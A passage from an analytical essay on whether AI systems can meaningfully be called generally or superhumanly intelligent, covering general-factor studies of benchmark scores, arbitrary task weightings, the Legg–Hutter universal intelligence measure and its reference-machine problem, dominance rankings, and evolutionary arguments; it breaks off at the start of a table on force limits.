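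In real data the effect is smaller. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks and found an average correlation between tasks of 0.64. When he subtracted the estimated effect of model size from each score, the average fell to 0.48. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, the better of two models on one task would also be better on another about 73 per cent of the time before the adjustment for size, and about 67 per cent of the time after it.

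This doesn't quite show how abilities would correlate among models of equal strength. Size accounted for only 12 to 52 per cent of the variation on each task, and models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training text. Controlling for those differences as well might lower the correlations further. Kearns concluded that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale, but his figures don't fully support that, because model size accounted for just under half the variation in his largest factor.

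Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, controlled for release date instead of model size. Newer models tend to be larger, but they also benefit from better training methods and data, so release date reflects some improvements that size does not. He used 19 models and five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component captured 90 per cent of the variation before he subtracted the trend over time and 77 per cent afterwards.

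*AGC-Bench* made a similar check by removing from its creativity scores what a measure of fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) could predict. The table gives the size of the largest factor before and after each correction. The shares for Kearns are approximate. Studies with fewer tests tend to get larger shares, so the useful comparison is within a row.

| Study | Sample | Share before | What was removed | Share after |
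|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | Release date | 77% |
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | 62% | Model size | 49% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 models, 6 creative areas | 81.5% | Fluid reasoning | 76.8% |

A large factor remains after each correction, but the corrections are all incomplete, and none of these studies compared models with the same size, data and training methods.

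Krakauer also divided the models by period, using four benchmarks. The first component captured 92 per cent of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 per cent among four models released from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that the general factor is splintering as developers build models that specialise in long reasoning, but acknowledges that four models are too few to support this. If four models had unrelated scores on four tests, the first component would still typically capture around 60 per cent, because so few models can differ from one another in only a few ways. The best models were also approaching full marks on some benchmarks, which leaves little variation to correlate.

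Even so, we should expect correlations to be lower among models of similar strength. In Krakauer's data, a programming benchmark and a hard general knowledge benchmark correlated at only 0.04. The knowledge benchmark is new, so the early, weak models were never tested on it, and the models tested on both were probably closer in overall ability. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between its benchmarks, but some of those benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

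### A common ability, a common cause or similar tests

One well-understood cause of the high correlations is that language models learn many subjects through the same task, predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. The text includes legal arguments, recipes, proofs and computer programs, so a model that predicts it better usually gets better at questions on all of them. Predictions improve smoothly when developers increase a model's size, its training data and the amount of computation together, a regularity that researchers call a scaling law.

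*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) builds on this idea. Ruan and colleagues condense each model's benchmark scores into a few numbers that represent its capability. They hypothesize that computation determines these numbers, which in turn determine performance on more complicated tasks. Model families differ in how efficiently they turn computation into capability.

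Abilities can rise together because they share a cause, even if no common ability underlies them. Larger towns have more dentists and more bakeries, but adding a bakery doesn't add a dentist. Similarly, a larger model trained on more text might acquire thousands of separate skills, each from a different part of the text. This would be Thomson's model of the mind with training data as the source of the small abilities, and it would produce high correlations without any central skill that the AI applies to everything.

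Epoch describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, but they work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

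Epoch takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since a focus on software did not also produce exceptional mathematical ability. It finds stronger evidence in developers' spending on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one general ability carried over to everything. This evidence is not conclusive either, because a developer might pay for accounting data and find that the model also gets better at law.

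Removing the general factor from benchmark scores can make abilities appear to trade off even if they don't. When Krakauer subtracted the first component from his five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He interprets some of the negative correlations as real trade-offs between abilities. But all five benchmarks had almost the same weight on that component, so a model's five remainders must add up to nearly zero. If it is above its general level on some benchmarks, it must be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this forces the average correlation to about −0.25 whatever the models are like.

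The ten correlations he found after removing release date avoid this problem, and all were positive. School arithmetic and programming correlated at 0.90, and competition mathematics and graduate science at 0.86, but school arithmetic and graduate science at only 0.47. So some abilities seem more closely related than others, though with 19 models the exact figures are uncertain.

Tests with similar content can also correlate highly without any deep underlying ability. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. Three of those nine tested general knowledge of different topics and correlated with one another at 0.98 to 0.99. None of the 12 tested spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, which are standard parts of human test batteries. But Ilić and Gignac point out that even the verbal tests in a well-known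 human battery correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the models they tested, so narrow content is probably not the whole explanation.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the reliability of the tests. Human tests are short because people get tired, while some of the tests for models had thousands of questions and so measured them with very little error. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at their six shortest tests, the average correlation dropped to 0.63.

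Epoch's data suggest that similar content has a fairly small effect on how strongly benchmarks correlate. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. However, the categories themselves are fairly similar. A model can answer most of the questions with text that someone can mark right or wrong, so the benchmarks leave out much of what people do with their minds, such as judging when a colleague is upset or running a business for a year.

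In Epoch's contingent world, where developers have to pay for each improvement, machines could still become superhuman at nearly everything. Epoch sees no limit in principle to how many improvements developers could buy while investment continues. The general factor would then measure how much developers had spent on a model across many abilities, which might have nothing else in common.

### GPT-3 and the self-driving car

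Alexander argued that intelligence is a useful bundle of correlations. One objection is that people's abilities may correlate because nearly everyone has working eyes, long-term memory, language and basic muscle control, which AI systems need not share. One critic argued that there is no good answer to whether GPT-3, an early language model, was smarter than a self-driving car, because their designs are too different.

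The critic illustrated the point with an imaginary "football quotient" that combines a written exam on the rules with a test on the pitch. Among people the two parts would probably correlate somewhat, because people who play tend to learn the rules. GPT-4 might do very well in the exam but could not play because it had no body, while a trained monkey might manage something on the pitch but would fail the exam. GPT-4 also had no long-term memory at the time, so it could perhaps pass a law exam but could not represent a client through a series of meetings. A program that used GPT-4 to play the building game Minecraft mined diamonds but could not build a house, because it could not see properly.

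A defender of Alexander replied that the critic was looking for shared design in the wrong place. Regions of a person's brain do different jobs but use the same kind of neurons, whose quality may vary from person to person. In AI systems, the amount of computation might have the same role as *g*. The defender argued that most of the progress over the previous 20 years had come from more computation and data, not from adding a separate module for each kind of task. The objection would have been sensible five years earlier, but general models were now taking over functions that used to need their own systems.

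Later models support the point about absorption. Epoch's benchmarks cover video, visual puzzles, operating a computer and running a simulated factory, and developers now enter the same model in many of them. The critic's examples are therefore out of date. But Claudiness separates skill at acting on a computer from skill at vision and advanced mathematics, which suggests that functions combined in one model do not necessarily improve at the same rate.

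Computation produces correlated abilities, and so resembles *g*, only in systems whose training covers many abilities, such as language models. More computation helps a chess program play better chess and might help a self-driving car drive better, but it won't teach the chess program to drive.

The defender also thought that the argument for an intelligence explosion would still work if machines had no *g*. One could restate it with a list of capacities in place of a single number, and it would be only slightly weaker. Chalmers's version does this for two capacities, *G* and *H*. The restated argument still needs progress in some capacities to bring progress in others. Correlations between different models cannot establish this, because they don't show what happens when someone improves one ability and leaves the rest alone.

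### Whether benchmarks measure general ability

Some researchers doubt that benchmark scores should count as evidence of intelligence. Dhar and colleagues separate three assumptions that people often make together: that a system should do many things well, that a fixed set of tasks can stand for all of them, and that success comes from a real inner property called intelligence. They accept only the first. In their example, an engineer who assumes handball and badminton represent all sports builds a robot that fails at polo.

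They also present graphs in which models that score higher on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, do not reliably score higher on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. The graphs are a good reason not to rely on one puzzle test, but they are weaker evidence against a general factor, since voters may prefer an answer because it is friendly or neatly laid out. The large factor studies also find that models that score higher on one benchmark usually score higher on others, at least when the models differ widely in ability.

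The agreement among benchmark scores may be partly artificial. Training data sometimes includes benchmark questions, and developers know which benchmarks the public will look at. Krakauer notes that this creates a feedback loop with no real equivalent in human testing. If a company prepares each new model for the same twenty benchmarks, all twenty scores will rise together even if the model gets no better at anything else. Kearns cites studies in which trivial changes, such as different names in an arithmetic problem, shifted models' scores drastically, though a person who understood the arithmetic would hardly notice them.

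For this reason, Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning skills a system has acquired through preparation. The same distinction appears in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, a survey of 303 researchers by Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025). The criteria for intelligence that respondents chose most often were handling new kinds of situations, adapting and reasoning, and more than half thought the language models of the time lacked each of these. Only 29 per cent agreed that those models were intelligent. They answered around the end of 2024, so the survey is a better guide to how researchers use the word "intelligence" than to what models can do now.

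The factor studies justify a rough ranking of language models. If one model is much stronger than another on a broad set of benchmarks, it will probably be stronger on a similar benchmark that neither has been tested on. The ranking works well for comparing models from different years and much less well for choosing between the best models of one year. It can't include a chess program or a self-driving car, because hardly any of the benchmarks apply to them.

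A general factor found among models doesn't automatically extend to people. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so ranking them by models' scores would give the wrong order of difficulty for people. A model could score higher than every other model on the general factor and still fail at something an ordinary person finds easy.

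## Ranking systems that are better at some tasks and worse at others

Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the term "strange intelligence" for a mind with an unfamiliar mix of strengths and weaknesses. They contrast it with familiar intelligence, which resembles ours in what it does or how it does it. A dog's intelligence, for example, is more familiar than an octopus's. They consider AI stranger than either, because evolution did not shape it and it has none of an animal's needs.

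Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image classifiers, programs that label pictures. A change too slight for people to notice can make a classifier get the label badly wrong. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that classifiers respond consistently to features of a picture that people can't see. They compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. In their view, a single absurd mistake or brilliant result doesn't establish how a system compares with people overall.

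### Weights that nothing fixes

Balancing a system's strengths against its weaknesses requires dividing thinking into types of task, weighting each type, measuring performance on each, and combining the results into one number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any model that does this is arbitrary. If one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, somebody can build another that is about as plausible and gives a very different number. Vision is one of their examples. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, but it isn't clear why that ability belongs on the same scale as solving verbal puzzles. Yet leaving it out would exclude much of what people do with their brains.

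The scores in this table are invented, with a maximum of 100 on each task.

| Task | Human | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History questions | 60 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Programming | 60 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Judging a colleague's mood | 90 | 50 | 92 | 88 |
| Planning a house move | 80 | 60 | 85 | 85 |

If all four tasks count equally, System A beats the human by 75 to 72.5. If history and programming are weighted 0.15 each and the other two tasks 0.35 each, the human wins by 77.5 to 67. If the tasks within each pair count equally, A leads when history and programming together make up more than about 46 per cent of the total weight.

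Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on how somebody divided the list into tasks, so equal weighting isn't neutral. If an examiner splits programming into writing programs and fixing them, and each half keeps the original scores, A leads by 79 to 70. If the examiner instead splits judging moods into judging them in person and by email, the human leads by 76 to 70.

The ranking also depends on the formula for combining the scores. A plain average lets great strength in one task make up for weakness in another. An examiner who thinks a mind is only as good as its worst ability could compare the lowest scores instead, and then the human wins by 60 to 50. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) takes an approach between these two. It scores systems on ten qualities, including planning, memory, control of a physical body and economic output, and combines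 the scores with a weighted geometric mean, which penalises lopsided systems. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a zero for any quality makes the result zero. Someone who thinks a brilliant mathematician does not need a body would choose a different formula, and no experiment could show which formula is right.

The argument has less force when abilities rise together. If systems that are good at history are nearly always good at judging moods, most weightings will rank them in the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge this indirectly when they say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that correlations are weak. They also allow that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". So they accept that some comparisons come out the same under any reasonable weights, and their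 argument rules out only a complete and exact ranking of minds.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) contains the most developed attempt to set the weights mathematically, now known as the Legg–Hutter score. They start by informally defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. An environment is whatever sends those observations and rewards, so it includes a goal as well as a world. For example, a game of chess against a particular opponent is an environment if winning brings a reward.

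They define the universal intelligence of an agent, which they call π, as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. The terms have these meanings:

- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies the environment, a quantity known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it.
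- 2^−K(μ) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

Some environments must count for more than others, because there are infinitely many of them and infinitely many equal weights can't add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but gives 58 next. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct because it follows from the simpler rule. Similarly, an agent that prefers simple explanations will score higher on average when simple environments have more weight.

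*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls the definition a conscientious effort but rejects its appeal to Occam's razor. Occam's razor favors simple explanations when we are guessing what the world is like. It doesn't follow that success in a simple world matters more than success in a complicated one, and people often pay most for help with complicated problems.

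The definition also involves weighting rewards over time. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn a reward of 0.9 on every turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 on every turn. After 100 turns the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the explorer leads by about 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much weight later rewards get. To avoid choosing this weight, Legg and Hutter cap the total reward each environment can give and treat the preference for early or late rewards as part of the environment.

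They then work out how some agents would rank. An agent that acts at random scores low. A simple program that remembers which action worked after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit regularities in many environments. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, scores below that program because it can only play chess. If specifying chess took 300 bits, to take an invented figure, perfect play would add only about 10^−90 to its score. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, scores highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

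Legg and Hutter do not know where humans would fall on their scale of universal intelligence. People would do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses, and most computable environments look nothing like the world we live in. They accept that some machine learning programs might have as much universal intelligence as a person, or more. This limits the score's use for defining "superhuman", because a program could score higher than any human by doing slightly better at millions of tiny abstract puzzles and still be useless at everything people need done.

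*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes a related complaint about the weights, pointing out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those below 100 bits.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter measure it on a "reference machine", which can be any computer that can run every program other computers can run. An interpreter is a program that makes one such machine behave like another. If the interpreter takes 100 bits, switching machines adds at most 100 bits to the complexity of anything. That is trivial for a file of a billion bits, but the weights in the score are powers of two, so 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

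In an example with only two environments, X and Y, an X specialist earns 0.9 in X and 0.1 in Y, and a Y specialist earns the reverse. On a machine where X takes 3 bits to specify and Y takes 10, the weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024, so the X specialist scores 0.113 and the Y specialist 0.013. On a machine where Y takes 3 bits and X takes 10, the scores are reversed.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change with the reference machine, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Hutter later proved with Leike, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that without some such restriction the effect has almost no limit. In one of their example environments, one first action leads to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, and any other leads to "hell", with no reward ever. They choose a reference machine that gives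 this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. Every agent that starts with any other action then scores below 0.001, and every agent that starts with the lucky action scores above 0.999, even if that action is to do nothing and the agent never does anything else.

More generally, they proved that for any agent a computer can run, some reference machine gives it a score as close as you like to the highest possible, and that another gives AIXI a score as close as you like to zero. AIXI can also perform badly if its own beliefs are based on a bad reference machine. For example, if it starts out nearly certain that any departure from a fixed routine leads to hell, it will stick to the routine. If that routine correctly predicts only every third digit in a random-looking string of zeros and ones, AIXI will get a third of the digits right, while an agent that tossed a coin would get half.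 Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which extends the theory of AIXI, acknowledges the result.

Leike and Hutter accept that the perverse machines in their proofs are unnatural choices, but nobody has found a definition of "natural" that singles out the good ones. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find machines that other machines can simulate easily. He imagined jumping at random from one machine to another, with a higher chance of a jump when the interpreter was shorter, and looked for the machines where one would spend most time in the long run. But the jumps never settle into a stable pattern. Another idea is to accept only machines with short interpreters to and from some standard machine. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), rejects this idea because which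 machines qualify then depends on the choice of standard. Requiring short interpreters might also fail to exclude the perverse machines. For the machine that makes AIXI follow a fixed routine, the interpreter in one direction can be as short as 10 bits. In the other direction, its length depends mainly on the complexity of the standard machine and of the routine, which can be as simple as "do nothing".

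*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) offers another defence, proposing that everyone agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would settle on because it is the obvious choice. If the interpreters that matter are all short on that machine, its exact design makes little difference. That argument concerns prediction, where changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors, whereas an agent that acts can lose everything through a single wrong first move. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a partial criterion for natural machines: a suitable class of machines must not allow arbitrary weights. This rules out some classes but leaves open which machine to use.

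According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), mathematicians in this field usually prove only theorems that hold for every reference machine. By that standard, one agent would count as more intelligent than another only if it scored higher on every reference machine. But then no two agents that ever act differently in the same situation could be ranked, because one can make either of them score higher by building an environment that rewards what it does differently and choosing a machine that gives that environment nearly all the weight.

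*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, gives a more recent version of the defence. They acknowledge that the choice of machine may be a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a predictor on it, so that real-world data determines the weights. They also suggest limiting the score to tasks of current or future human interest. Either change would make the measure more relevant to people, but someone would then have to decide which sources and tasks are interesting, a decision Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid by using mathematics.

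### Comparing without a score

System B in the table beats the human by 35 points at history and programming, by 5 at planning a move and by 2 at judging moods. Its lead in the weighted average is therefore between 2 and 35 points, whatever the weights are. One system dominates another when it is at least as good on every task and better on some. B dominates the human, so we can call it superhuman on these four tasks without deciding how much each task counts.

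Dominance also requires much weaker assumptions about the measurements than an overall score does. Averaging the marks for history and mood-judging treats ten points in one as worth ten in the other. To establish dominance, an examiner only needs to know who did better on each task, so an ordinal scale is enough. The examiner could square every history mark or take its logarithm, and B would still be ahead.

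The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) to Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell argued that a machine could exceed human abilities on all the dimensions that matter. He added that if "smarter than humans" were meaningless, "smarter than gorillas" would be too, and gorillas would have nothing to fear from humans. The gorilla argument does not depend on dominance, since gorillas can presumably do some mental tasks better than people can. People control gorillas' future because they are far better at the tasks that give them control.

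Dominance leaves some pairs of systems unranked, as does the ordering that Alexander accepted for strength. It can't rank System A against the human, because each is better than the other at something. It also doesn't measure how much more intelligent B is, so it can't support talk of "orders of magnitude".

A system could also dominate one person without being superhuman. The human in the table scores 60 at history, but a historian might score 97, above B's 95. To be superhuman at each task, a system has to beat a composite of the best historian, the best programmer, the best judge of moods and the best planner. Nobody is all of these at once, so the composite is much stronger than any real person.

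Genewein and colleagues set an even higher bar. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that exceeds large groups of experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The ASI definition excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, because each is superhuman in only one domain. The expert group can be any size that suits the task, so if one genius would do better alone, the system has to beat the genius. The system should also be faster than the group, perhaps ten times as fast. A single ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so comparing it with a group is fairer than comparing a single program with one.

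They considered another definition, under which a system counts as ASI if adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves its results. They preferred their own definition, partly because people assisted by AI might still improve the results of a system far beyond unaided humans. In principle, people could also match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and asking it for the answer, which is one reason their definition gives the experts only ten years and the technology of 2010.

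They say they don't use the Legg–Hutter score literally, and their working definition hardly depends on it. That definition is close to dominance, but with "virtually all" in place of "all", an allowance Bostrom's definition also makes. Like Chilson and Schwitzgebel, they expect real systems to have jagged profiles, better than people at some things and worse at others. A jagged profile is compatible with ASI if even the low points are nearly all above the human level.

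### How the list of tasks affects dominance

Dominating the human gets harder as the list of tasks gets longer and more finely divided. System B scores 92 at judging moods, against 90 for the human. But that 92 could be an average of 98 for judging moods by email and 86 for judging them in person. If the list counted these as separate tasks and the human scored 90 at both, B would lose at judging moods in person and no longer dominate, even though its abilities hadn't changed. Conversely, if the list combined all four tasks into one exam with equal marks, System A would dominate by beating the human 75 to 72.5.

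Leike and Hutter proved that if the list of tasks includes every computable environment, no agent dominates any other. They find the first situation in which two agents act differently, then construct an environment that leads to that situation and from then on gives maximum reward to one agent and nothing to the other. Either agent can be the one rewarded, so neither AIXI nor a human dominates an agent that does nothing.

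These environments need not be exotic. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. Anyone who says yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds every sensible person says yes, and on the thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who says it. A person too dim to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter use the story to explain why they judge an agent by its average performance over many environments. It is also a reason not to require a superhuman system to win in every environment, since in some of them a less intelligent agent can do better by luck.

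So the list has to leave some tasks out, and the natural restriction is to tasks that people do or want done. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that any such list is biased towards human concerns. They point out that we can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads. If we enter a self-driving car in a chess tournament and blame it for failing, they say, we risk being as unfair as a dolphin that blamed us for our poor skills in its environment. This is a strong objection to ranking all minds by human tasks, but a weaker one to the word "superhuman", which already makes humans the standard. If a machine did better than the best people at everything people do, the fact that dolphins were still better at echolocation would hardly affect whether the machine was superhuman.

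Even a list restricted to human tasks could be very long. Suppose a system has a 99 per cent chance of beating the best humans on any given task, and that its results on different tasks are independent. Its chance of beating them on all of 100 tasks is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent. On all of 1,000 tasks the chance is about one in 23,000, although the system would lose on only ten of them on average. To have an even chance of winning all 1,000, it would need a 99.93 per cent chance on each.

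But results on different tasks are seldom independent. If the 1,000 tasks fall into 20 groups of 50, and a system that wins one task in a group always wins the others, its chance of winning all 1,000 is 0.99^20, or 82 per cent. A less extreme assumption is that the system's leads over humans follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5 between any two tasks, because half of their variation comes from a shared cause. The chance of winning all of 100 tasks is then about 76 per cent, and of winning all 1,000 about 52 per cent.

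The high correlations among benchmark scores do not settle which of these cases is realistic, because they describe how models differ from each other. Every language model could share the same weak spot, so a model's lead over people could still vary from task to task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages over machines as long as the two are built differently, so they think an uneven system is much more likely than one that outperforms us at virtually everything. This is a prediction about which systems will exist, and it could be correct even if superintelligence is a coherent idea.

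A system can lose to a human at a few tasks without it mattering much. System C in the table has the same scores as B except that it gets 88 at judging moods, two points below the human. C doesn't dominate the human, but it ranks higher overall unless judging moods gets more than 71 per cent of the total weight. The threshold is that low only if all the remaining weight goes to planning, where C leads by just five points. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could still construct a model that ranks the human above C, but they would find it difficult to make it plausible.

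"Virtually all" can be understood in the same way. It brings back the need for weights, but very rough ones are usually enough when a system has large leads at almost every task and small deficits at a few. The exception is when a small deficit has large consequences. In landing an aircraft, a two-point deficit could be the difference between a safe landing and a crash, and being superhuman at the other 999 of 1,000 tasks would not make up for it.

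### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

Some researchers doubt that the "general" in "superhuman general intelligence" means anything. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that even humans lack general intelligence. They say that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and that we mistake this for generality because we can't see our own blind spots. Walking across a room feels easier to us than chess, but chess turned out to be much easier for computers. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human chess player ever. He isn't good at chess compared with the best programs, and we think he is because humans in general are so bad at it.

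They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method can do better on some problems only by doing worse on others. The same is true of prediction. For example, a program might see the digits 0, 0, 0 and have to predict whether the next one will be 0 or 1. One rule is to repeat the last digit, and another is to switch. If every possible sequence counts equally, half of those that start 0, 0, 0 continue with a 0 and half with a 1, so both rules are right half the time.

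Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a truly general system isn't feasible, and they list Legg and Hutter's definition among those that fail for this reason. But the theorem gives all problems equal weight, and most possible problems are patternless. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, which have patterns to find, so some agents do score higher than others on their measure. Their choice of weights is open to criticism, but not on the grounds that every method would tie. If anything, the theorem supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel, because it means that any ranking of general ability must treat some problems as more important or more likely than others.

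A second argument, from Goldfeder and colleagues, is that a system which spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost nothing left for each, so a specialist will outperform it. They say that the AI that folds our proteins should not also fold our laundry. They accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common, but warn that it can hurt when tasks compete for space in the same model. They may well be right that a specialist machine will usually beat a generalist built with the same resources. But a generalist that came second to a specialist at every task would still be superhuman if it did better than every human at all of them.

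Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, rejected LeCun's view in a post on X in December 2025, before the paper appeared. He wrote that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains "are in fact extremely general". Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right. They argued that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. They claimed that the brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data.

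Goldfeder and colleagues replied that they were not confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence, because humans have neither. Universal intelligence means acting well in all computable environments, which no person does. General intelligence, as Hassabis seems to use the term, means the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They wrote that even if the brain could do this in theory, people have too little time, memory and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems.

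The two sides mostly disagree about what "general" means. Generality in Hassabis's sense is too easy to achieve, since an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory and time could compute anything computable, and nobody would call it intelligent for that reason alone. Generality in the sense that Goldfeder and colleagues attack is impossible for anything with finite resources. Neither sense helps much in comparing a person with a machine, which requires generality to come in degrees, so that one system is more general than another if it can do well at a wider range of tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the word this way, as do Legg and Hutter.

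Goldfeder and colleagues, who do not object to the idea of superhuman ability, propose replacing AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to learn useful tasks that humans can't do. A system with this ability may need training for each task, and it does not have to exceed humans at all of them at once. A crane that engineers could convert into a car or a submarine would be adaptable in this sense, even though it could not lift, drive and dive at the same time.

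Goldfeder and colleagues would measure a system by how fast it learns new skills, which they consider more practical than testing it on an endless list of skills it already has. But one system may learn languages quickly and games slowly while another does the opposite, so ranking them requires deciding which skills count for more. Goldfeder and colleagues consider only tasks with "utility" and leave others to define the term.

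## Whether performance can continue past the best human

Chess programs beat the best human players, so performance on at least one difficult mental task can exceed the best human's. For tasks that machines have not mastered, the same claim needs an argument, and the usual one starts from how humans evolved.

### The argument from evolution

Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal leave descendants. Planning, talking and learning must have helped our ancestors do this, but the ability to prove theorems did not. Bigger brains also had drawbacks. A human brain is about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Once a slightly bigger brain would have left our ancestors with fewer descendants overall, selection stopped favouring it, even if it would have made them better at thinking.

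Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists the physical limits of the human brain. It has about 100 billion neurons, which fire at most a few hundred times a second and send signals at no more than a few hundred metres a second. It runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. A computer can fill a warehouse, draw megawatts and send signals at the speed of light. Carlsmith concludes that human abilities are nowhere near a hard limit.

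Humans would be the best possible mathematicians only if two unrelated limits coincided: the brain size beyond which further growth gave hunter-gatherers no net benefit, and the level of mathematical ability that no possible system could exceed. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that we are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have built a civilisation, because our ancestors' brains grew over millions of years and people started building civilisations soon afterwards by evolutionary standards.

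TechRadar's *Humanity may have hit the pinnacle of evolution* reports Cambridge University research suggesting that human brains may have reached their maximum capacity for intelligence. But a limit on living tissue that a body has to feed and carry doesn't apply to a warehouse full of chips.

The argument is weaker for abilities that selection worked on directly, because selection sometimes reaches a physical limit. A rod cell in the eye can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. The eye as a whole is less sensitive. Selig Hecht and colleagues found in 1942 that people need roughly 100 photons at the front of the eye to notice a faint flash, because the rods absorb only about a tenth of them. We should expect less room to surpass people at seeing, walking or reading faces than at algebra or programming, which people took up too recently for selection to have had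 much effect.

The argument also doesn't establish how far performance could exceed the best human's, or what resources that would require. AI Impacts (2022) treats possibility and feasibility as separate steps. It argues that superhuman systems are probably physically possible, that this suggests people can build them, and that the similarity between current AI and human minds is weak further evidence.

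Clock speed is a poor guide to how fast a machine would think, because it leaves out how much computation thinking takes. Carlsmith repeats Bostrom's figure that computer clocks run about ten million times faster than neurons fire. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that a supercomputer with a million processors would have to simulate 100,000 neurons on each, which cuts the advantage to a factor of a hundred. If each neuron took a thousand operations to simulate, and a processor did one operation per tick, the machine would run at a tenth of the brain's speed. This estimate could be far too low, because real processors do many operations per tick and a machine may not need to simulate neurons to think.

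### How far the limits of force lie above muscle

Muscles evolved under similar constraints, and the limits of force are much easier to calculate. This table gives approximate forces for a cross-section of one square centimetre.

| Material or device | Force |
|---|---|
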